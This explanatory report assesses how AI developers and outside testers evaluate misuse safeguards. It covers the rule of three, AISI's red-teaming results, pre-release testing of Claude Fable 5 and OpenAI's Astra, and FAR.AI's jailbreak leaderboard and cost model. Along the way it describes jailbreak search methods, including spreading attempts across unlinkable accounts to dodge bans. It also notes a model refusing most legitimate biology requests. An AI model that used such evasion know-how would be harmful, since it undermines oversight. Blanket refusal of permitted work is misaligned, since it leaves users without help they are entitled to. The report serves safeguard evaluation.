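The developer lowers the share of novel attacks by finding new ones and training on them. That share therefore depends on whether attackers or the developer work faster, and a measurement made before release goes out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks develop after deployment. Pramod and colleagues also expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, because an adversary can always be more creative than the benchmark.

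Network security has long used two kinds of detection system. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises the trade-off between them. Systems that match traffic against the signatures of known attacks are precise but miss new variants, while systems that flag departures from normal behavior can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. A misuse monitor that looks for anything unusual faces the same trade-off. On the hypothetical service, suppose half of the ten dangerous conversations are novel attacks, and a broader monitor raises recall on those from 40% to 60% while its false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. It would catch one more dangerous conversation a day and raise 90,000 more false alarms.

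### What a test that finds nothing can show

Suppose testers attack a safeguard n times and every attempt fails. If each attempt independently had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

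If the true rate were exactly 3/n, an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The users of a popular model can make far more attempts than any test team.

The same rule applies to tests that find no false alarms. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety filter in English, Ukrainian and mixed language. In three categories of harm, the filter flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases per category. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate below about 2.6%, and *SITO*'s slightly more cautious estimate puts the upper limit at 3.2%. If the rate were 3.2% and 1% of messages were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct. In the three categories where the filter did raise false alarms, 18–36% of flags would be correct. To show a false-positive rate below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless cases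 without a false alarm.

For attacks, a more serious problem is the assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, because real attackers learn from each failure. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, so a blind guess works one time in a thousand. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, anyone who listens can open it in at most 30 tries. Testers who made 300 blind guesses without success would be right that a blind guess works less than 1% of the time, but they would badly overestimate how long the lock would hold against someone listening for the click. A refusal or a fallback notice can give an attacker similar information.

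*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, applies the rule of three to models on which its tests found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. It converts the limit on the success rate into a minimum cost of finding such a jailbreak, if one exists. The tests used attacks prepared in advance and deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses. The minimum therefore applies to someone searching through a similar collection of prepared attacks, and an attacker who adapts might pay much less.

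Repetition and grading errors can also make n misleading. When several successful jailbreaks are variations on one technique, Timm and colleagues discount the near-duplicates in their cost estimates, and failed attempts call for similar caution. A thousand variations on ten ideas may provide little more evidence than ten attempts, and ten failures only put the success rate below about 26%. Their automated grader also missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers judged harmful. If a grader misses a quarter of all successes, a test with no recorded success puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 4/n instead of 3/n.

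### Making the search long enough to notice

A safeguard that can't stop a determined attacker may still detect them. Suppose each failed attempt has a 2% chance of being flagged, independently of the others. An attacker who needs 10 attempts on one account has an 18% chance of at least one flag. With 200 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. This is the main argument for making jailbreaks slow to find even when developers can't prevent them entirely.

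But developers ban individual accounts, and an attacker can use many. If the attacker spreads the 200 attempts over 20 accounts that the developer can't link, each account makes only 10 attempts and has an 18% chance of a flag. If the developer bans each account at its first flag, the attacker loses about four accounts but still completes about 183 of the 200 attempts. If the developer can link the accounts, a flag on one exposes them all, and the chance of detection is 98% again.

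Banning at the first flag would also be very unfair. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest user has an 18% chance of at least one flag in 200 conversations. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alert is costly and ignoring alerts makes the system useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. A simple version would be to ban at the third flag. If false alarms were independent, only about 0.1% of honest users would get three in 200 conversations. In practice they aren't independent, since a security professional may set off the same filter every day. Waiting for a third flag would also give an attacker with one account 150 attempts on average before a ban, up from 50, and an attacker with 20 accounts would most likely lose no accounts.

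*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn this sort of reasoning into a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the paper's example, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain against the time they spend. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds time to their score, because a real ban would interrupt the search. The time added for each ban depends on how hard a separate team finds it to get around identity checks and open a new account.

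The developer then asks how many people would still persist. Let Q be the number of requests that an attacker would make per day to an unprotected model, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The model assumes that

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where each p is the chance of causing the harm after the given amount of time. Safeguards therefore leave the attacker's eventual chance of success alone and only postpone it. If a project would take 30 days with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes another 60, the risk falls to the extent that people give up between day 30 and day 90. Estimating how many would do so is largely guesswork, and Clymer and colleagues themselves call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

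It is also hard to apply to threats where a few answers could do great harm, because the attacker may finish before the developer can respond. For slower threats, the researchers simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly became available to everyone. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the chosen limit, so a developer that fixes such problems within one month would have enough time.

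In that situation, the long search for a jailbreak no longer protects anyone, because one person does the work, perhaps with no harmful intent, and publishes the result. Everyone who copies it skips the failed attempts that might have exposed them, so the developer has to detect the working jailbreak or learn that it has been published. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the red team keep working after release and look for jailbreaks wherever attackers might find them, including on social media and black markets.

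## Expert red-teaming before release

Before a release, developers ask specialists to attack a model's safeguards and record how far they get. Specialists can invent techniques that the monitors' training data doesn't contain, so red-teaming is one of the few ways to try novel attacks on a safeguard before real attackers do. The strength of the evidence depends on how the organisers set up the exercise.

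### Setting up the exercise

The organisers first decide what the safeguards must prevent, then turn that into specific tasks or questions, because a goal like "no help with cyberattacks" is too vague to test. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote tasks that included exploiting software flaws, creating ransomware and worms, and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that its less capable models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If testers couldn't get Fable 5 to do one of these tasks, the safeguards had probably stopped it, since the task wasn't too hard for the model.

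Testers' access varies widely. Some use the ordinary public interface and learn only that the system refused or switched to a fallback. Others can see which classifier blocked a request, or return to the point just before the block and try something else. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the internal red-teamers who attacked that model had even more information, including the company's safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Failure by testers with this much information is better evidence that a safeguard works than failure by an ordinary user. If these testers succeed, an outsider might still need much longer to do the same.

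Some testers also get a version of the model with the safeguards off. They compare its answers with those obtained through jailbreaks to see whether a jailbreak gives an attacker the model's full ability or a degraded one.

The organisers also have to set a time limit and decide whether to ban testers as they would ban customers. Bans let the exercise measure whether the developer notices someone searching for a jailbreak, and not only how well the filters block, but testers then lose paid hours to opening new accounts. The time penalties in Clymer and colleagues' safety case avoid this loss.

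Finally, red-teaming requires a definition of success. For Astra, OpenAI first checked how much forbidden behavior a jailbreak unlocked and then how much of its ability the model kept. In cybersecurity, it measured this on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working exploits. A jailbreak that makes the model cooperative but unable to write a working exploit gets a lower severity rating. That is sensible if the concern is serious attacks, but counting only completed attacks leaves out partial successes.

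### The UK institute's five principles

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested most leading developers' safeguards by attacking them, proposed five principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025. The paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage rule against cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent customers from carrying them out. AISI also wants the developer to name the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it makes, since a safeguard that stops a casual attacker may not stop a criminal group. Anthropic came fairly close to this with Fable 5. It made a testable claim when it wrote that it expected the cyber classifiers to withstand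 several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful output, access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the protection effective over time. Readers can use the list to see what a red-team exercise left out, such as how well the company vets its trusted-access customers if testers attacked only the filters.

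The third principle is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Developers can gather it by red-teaming single components or the whole system, running fixed sets of test prompts, and using automated attacks. AISI recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

The developer then needs a plan for regular retesting. OpenAI does part of this with regression tests, trying old jailbreaks on each new system. These tests can show that the old jailbreaks still fail, but somebody also has to keep looking for new ones.

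Finally, the developer decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It writes a justification that they meet the stated requirements and will continue to meet them, shows it to outsiders for criticism, and ideally publishes a version with sensitive details removed. OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report on Astra, which informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to launch, and published a summary. The decision is hard to make rigorously because hours of failed attacks don't translate directly into a level of risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as an example of how to do it.

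The five principles describe a procedure but don't set a pass mark, so a developer could follow all of them and still choose a requirement that is too easy to meet.

### How much effort the attacks take

AISI often measures safeguards by how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. It had found one in every system it had tested by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Under these attacks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as they would have without safeguards.

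The effort needed to break safeguards had risen sharply, though. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Breaking the older model's safeguards took 10 minutes of expert time, while the newer model's took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

The two times measure somewhat different work, because the testers used an already public vulnerability on the older model but had to develop a novel jailbreak for the newer one, which took seven hours. The newer safeguards had apparently dealt with well-known attacks. That is progress, but the monitoring on one of the best-protected systems of its time still failed against a new attack.

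The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies widely by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his red team at AISI needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. A company can therefore truthfully report that its biology safeguards are strong while people post screenshots on social media of the same model giving harmful answers on other topics. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

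AISI attributes most of the variation in how well models resist attacks to how much companies invest in their safeguards. It found little sign that more capable models are automatically safer. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in attack resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that its monitor doesn't.

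In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Today gives the same time for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings, where the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

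The figures of six hours in 2026 and seven in 2025 are hard to compare because one is for hacking and the other for biology, which had long been better defended. They therefore don't show that safeguards had stopped improving. The testers had changed too. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. An hour of work by a team with two years of practice and better software is not equivalent to an hour in 2024. Expert hours also leave out the computation that automated attacks use.

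No newer figure of this kind appears in the titles and summaries of AISI's red-team posts up to 23 November 2026. The closest is its interim result on Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic combined tests by a government institute, private firms, bounty hunters and its own staff. Many of the outside testers attacked Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had fitted with very similar safeguards, rather than Fable itself.

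| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5, launch version of the safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; unfinished at launch | Harmful answers to single questions; some multi-step work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for single tasks |
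| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more looking for a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not specified (most outside firms attacked the Opus 4.8 version) | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
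| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch version of the safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | Fable complied with none of the harmful single requests |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The 1,000-hour figure comes from the public bounty, so it applies to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems weren't identical, because it had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. It also estimated the hours from the number of attempts. At 1,000 hours for 100,000 attempts, each took about 36 seconds on average, so a large share were probably quick tries or small variations rather than carefully planned attacks. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

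Participants worked under restrictions that a real attacker might not face. They had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. In the private competition, identity checks and the short duration kept the number of attempts low. Nobody succeeded, and Anthropic began paying participants by the hour instead, partly to keep them interested.

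AISI got further. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After roughly two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where Fable sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were working on changes to the attack that they thought might achieve this. AISI warned that these were interim results from a compressed testing window. It had needed to adapt its methods substantially to long agentic tasks, so the time spent shouldn't be used to compare Fable with other models.

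Whether the safeguards lasted the several days Anthropic expected depends on the type of misuse. They held for less than a day against single harmful questions. They were still holding against attempts to complete a whole cyberattack when Anthropic released the model, but the effort to break them was unfinished.

Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Anthropic's changes therefore delayed a known attack but didn't stop it. The jailbreaks the firm found for simpler tasks didn't transfer to other tasks.

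The internal test gives the clearest comparison between models. Anthropic's automated red-teamer was a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing. It could restart or rewind after a block and break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Since the attacker and the tasks stayed the same, the drop must come largely from the new safeguards. But Anthropic had trained Fable's classifiers partly on attacks by internal automated red-teamers, which may have used similar methods. The 5% figure is therefore a better estimate for known styles of attack than for new ones.

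Anthropic also ran Fable on ExploitBench with the safeguards on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. This is high recall on undisguised exploit work, but the flag count doesn't measure how much the model had already done before each flag.

For Fable 5.1, which followed in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That wording leaves room for less severe ones.

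### What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI tested Astra's own refusals separately from the complete system. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This gap may somewhat overstate Astra's improvement. The system card explains that OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. To check whether Astra had learned more than its training examples, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. Astra's refusal rates were still high.

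OpenAI tested the complete system, including classifiers and monitors as well as refusals, and grouped the tests by how new the attacks were. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on established attacks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits. It added protections against these jailbreaks and was still testing those protections against adapted attacks.

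This is among the most useful published evidence on whether monitoring catches new kinds of attack. Astra's safeguards handled known attacks and variations on them but failed against some new techniques. The searchers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, so outsiders would probably need longer to find the same techniques. They also had a great deal of computing power. One part of the automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. This estimate covers only the model under attack, excluding the attackers' own models.

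Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards. Unlike ordinary customers, they received feedback on which stage had blocked a request, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's account of their work doesn't name the firms or give their hours, which makes the result harder to judge. Their failure to find a jailbreak would be much stronger evidence for the safeguards if each firm had spent three months trying rather than a week.

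SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. SecureBio counted an answer as a refusal if it avoided the substance of the question. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio had cautioned that the answers that get through vary a lot in how dangerous they are, so the 17.1% of requests that Astra should have refused but didn't isn't a measure of risk.

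These results don't show whether Fable or Astra is better protected, because the testers had different tasks, access and standards of success. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make such results easier to compare.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, criticized Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for including almost nothing about biology safeguards. The report didn't even specify that the company used classifiers to block harmful answers. The post found decent evidence of robust biology safeguards from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, but complained that xAI claimed to have filters against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked. This criticism is about older models and doesn't show how Google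 tested its later Gemini 4 Argon.

### From "none found" to "safe"

A failed search for a jailbreak is stronger evidence of a model's safety when the searchers had a good chance of finding one. By that standard, most of the published exercises are rather weak. Users could easily exceed the effort of a thousand-hour bounty programme, since a hundred people spending ten hours each would match it and Anthropic counts Fable's potential users in the hundreds of millions. The rule of three can't be applied to 100,000 tries of very uneven quality, because it requires at least a known number of comparable attempts.

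Who does the red-teaming matters more than how long they spend. AISI's red-teamers, who had experience with many earlier systems, got further against Fable in about two days than the bounty participants did against its stand-in in roughly 1,000 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because AISI counted answers to single questions while the bounty required a completed task. Still, it would be odd to give the participants' failure more weight because they spent more time.

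A bounty hunter who is paid only for success has good reason to give up on a hard target and look for an easier one, while a criminal who wants what a particular model can do may persist. Someone with a very valuable technique may prefer to keep it secret. Identity checks also exclude people who want to hide their identity from the company, probably including some of the most relevant attackers.

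AISI's record is another reason for caution. Suppose an observer is 95% sure, because AISI broke every earlier system, that a new one also has a universal jailbreak that experts could find. Suppose also that a short exercise would find it 60% of the time. If the exercise finds nothing, the observer should still be about 88% sure that it exists:

(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05) ≈ 0.88

Both starting figures are invented, but a brief search is only weak evidence against a strong expectation. In a real example of the same problem, expert red-teamers broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade after paid testers had failed.

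The developer also writes the summary, and its choice of findings can give readers a very different impression. "No universal jailbreak" and "a working jailbreak within hours" are both accurate descriptions of Fable's testing. Anthropic deserves credit for printing AISI's findings in the institute's own words and listing the limits of its bounty. Outsiders can check how openly a company reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares the card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it assesses the documentation, not the models, so it can't confirm that the safeguards work.

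### Delay as the goal

Developers reply that they never promised perfect safeguards. OpenAI thinks any model built with deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it wants finding one to take considerable time and effort. Anthropic made the same argument at greater length in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued when a government order led it to switch the model off in June 2026. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently achieve perfect resistance. It wants ordinary jailbreaks to unlock very little and universal ones to take a lot of resources to develop, and it aims to catch anyone who succeeds through monitoring.

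AISI gives another reason to value delay. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities eventually become cheap and hard to control. Strong safeguards on the leading models can postpone that point and give defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time, for example, to put the same abilities to beneficial use first.

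This defence is reasonable, and a safeguard isn't useless just because experts eventually broke it. But if safety depends on noticing attackers while they search, developers should report from each red-team exercise how soon their monitoring would have flagged each tester, whether they could have linked the tester's accounts, and how long they took to fix the vulnerability. Anthropic's published results for Fable's cyber safeguards give the effort and the outcome but not the time to detection. They are therefore mainly evidence about the filters, while the argument for delay relies just as much on the monitoring.

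A single average of expert hours can also be misleading. The delay was a few hours for someone who wanted Fable to answer single questions, and at least several days for someone who wanted a complete cyberattack.

### Government access before release

AISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2026, it was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos Preview, The New York Times reported. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million that year.

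For the next generation, Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Mythos 5 to measure its hacking ability and, separately, the launch version of Fable's safeguards to attack. Testing the launch version matters because results from an earlier one can be out of date by release. According to Anthropic, the US government also took part in red-teaming Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. Anthropic quotes AISI at length in its account of the cyber tests but doesn't attribute any result to the US government, so the public can't tell what the government's testers tried or found.

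AISI has no regulatory power and doesn't learn how developers train their leading models. When it reports a weakness, the company usually tries to fix it and sends the result back for AISI to attack again. But AISI can't make a company delay a release, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 while AISI was still improving its attack. AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. Keeping working jailbreaks private is understandable, but AISI's secrecy leaves the developer's system card as the main public record of many tests.

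To measure a model's full ability, evaluators need to test it with the safeguards off. Such testing is itself dangerous, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

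## Automated tests that compare companies' safeguards

A developer's own red-teaming can show whether its safeguards have improved, but it is a poor way to compare companies because each one sets its own tasks and standards. An automated comparison runs the same attacks on every model and grades the answers with the same software. The results show whose safeguards are weaker against those attacks, and by how much. However, a fixed set includes only attacks prepared in advance.

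### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is the most detailed comparison of this kind. Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (also called xAI). They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and rewrote many because companies patch exact prompts that circulate widely. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

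The test included 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with little or no legitimate use, which outside specialists reviewed. The other half were plainly harmful and used less technical language.

Trying every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team tested in stages. Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. The screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

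| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak in random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated minimum $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated minimum $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But expert and random attacks tended to succeed for the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations involving Grok or Gemini, their success rates had a correlation of 0.93. The expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without finding new ones.

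The team found no universal attack in biology on any of the four models, although it had found ten on the older Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the technical results do not support a claim that strong.

Filters may explain the difference. When the team sent the biology requests without any jailbreak, Google's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked 81% to 100% of them before the model began to answer. They blocked none of the cyber requests this way and relied on the model to refuse. Both companies therefore seem able to build filters that withstand these attacks, but hadn't extended them to every dangerous subject. Other approaches can also work, since Sol resisted the chemical attacks even though OpenAI's system blocked under 3% of the chemical requests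 before the model began to answer.

The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) claims that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once". That is true of universal jailbreaks, but Sol answered one of the 36 technical cyber requests when the team sent each one ten times without a jailbreak.

These results are direct evidence about whether safeguards catch new attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have trained on every one of these combinations, so Fable 5 and Sol must have learned something more general than a list of known prompts. But most of the techniques in the combinations were public, so the test is much weaker evidence about how the safeguards would handle an unpublished technique.

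### How to put a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the costs for Grok and Gemini in the table by dividing its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and can stop after finding it. The average can also mislead if ten successes are variations on a single idea, because an attacker who hasn't found that idea gains little from the other nine. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a thrifty attacker who tries the prepared attacks in random order:

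1. The attacker tries an attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed.
2. If it survives, they test it on 103 requests in total, to be fairly sure that it works at least 75% of the time.
3. They repeat this with new attacks until one passes.

The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × D

where c is the price of one request, s is the share of attacks that survive the first test, N is the number of attacks in the collection, W is the expected number that would pass both tests, and D is a correction for near-duplicates.

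Suppose a request costs 2 cents and 10% of attacks pass the first test. The attacker then sends an average of 17.5 requests per attack, which costs 35 cents. If one attack in 100 passes both tests, the attacker can expect to spend $35 to find one that does, or $70 if the correction factor for near-duplicates is 2.

With the real data, the statistical model estimates that a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, in the four domains where the team found any, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Grok is still the cheapest AI model to break, but cyber, its cheapest domain in the simple average at $24, is the most expensive of the four in the statistical model. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates.

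If no attack works, W is zero and the formula can't be used. The team then sets W to about 3, following the rule of three, and gets a minimum of $14,200. This figure is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok, so readers can't use it to tell whether Fable is harder to break than Sol. It also depends on the size of the test, so twice as many failed attacks would have doubled the minimum without any change in the models. The formula gives an average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

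FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares Grok's simple average with this modelled minimum. If both figures come from the model, breaking Fable or Sol still costs at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as breaking Gemini. The dollar figures are less meaningful than these ratios because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

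### Checking the graders

Three automated graders, all using GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether an answer complied with the request, was relevant to it, and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. An answer had to pass all three. To check the graders, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. A second person also labelled a fifth of these, and the two sets of labels mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

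The graders agreed with the human labels on 89% of answers. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed about 24% of real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. These are the rates after reviewers relabelled all 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. Before that, the miss rate was 28.5%. The reviewers did not recheck answers where the graders and the human labels agreed, so the final rates may slightly overstate the graders' accuracy.

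In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and wouldn't count as universal. The lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It is still some evidence, because the same graders recognised ten on Grok 4.3.

The labelled sample contained no answers from Fable 5 or Sol, but it included 200 from the older Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the reviewers found no successful jailbreak among them. That makes it more plausible that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models actually resisted, but the graders' miss rate on such models remains unknown. The reviewers weren't specialists in weapons or biology, and FAR.AI did not assess whether the harmful advice was accurate.

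### What a fixed set of attacks misses

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Some of its attacks included follow-up messages, but these were fixed in advance.

Fixed attacks can miss large differences between models. FAR.AI's fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak on either Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. But Anthropic's automated red-teamer, which changes its approach when blocked, completed 57% of its hacking tasks on Opus 4.8 and only 5% on Fable 5. Completing one short task is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic says that some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic's test also covers only its own models, so its results can't be used to rank companies. Running one adaptive attacker against every company's model would combine the advantages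 of both tests.

According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% to 73%, while Claude models went from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8%. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results could therefore pick the wrong model. Settings also matter, as turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its 88% failure rate in conversations.

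Human experts have also succeeded where the fixed attacks failed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, but AISI had found one in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launch, so FAR.AI may have tested stronger safeguards than AISI did. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which one of the leaderboard's researchers co-wrote, reports that a universal jailbreak also got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

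The leaderboard doesn't measure account monitoring either. In the invented example above, the attacker would send about 1,750 harmful requests before finding a jailbreak, or 3,500 with the correction for near-duplicates. That should give a developer many chances to notice, but FAR.AI's cost formula has no term for banned accounts. A company with mediocre filters would get no credit for excellent offline monitoring.

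A model could also top this ranking by refusing everything. Fable 5's system blocked all the harmful requests that FAR.AI sent without a jailbreak, but at launch it also refused most legitimate biology requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, an earlier comparison, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports how often each model refuses the harmless prompts. A similar measure would make FAR.AI's results easier to interpret.

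### How quickly the rankings date

FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard as companies released new models. On 11 November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results, although all four companies had newer models by then.

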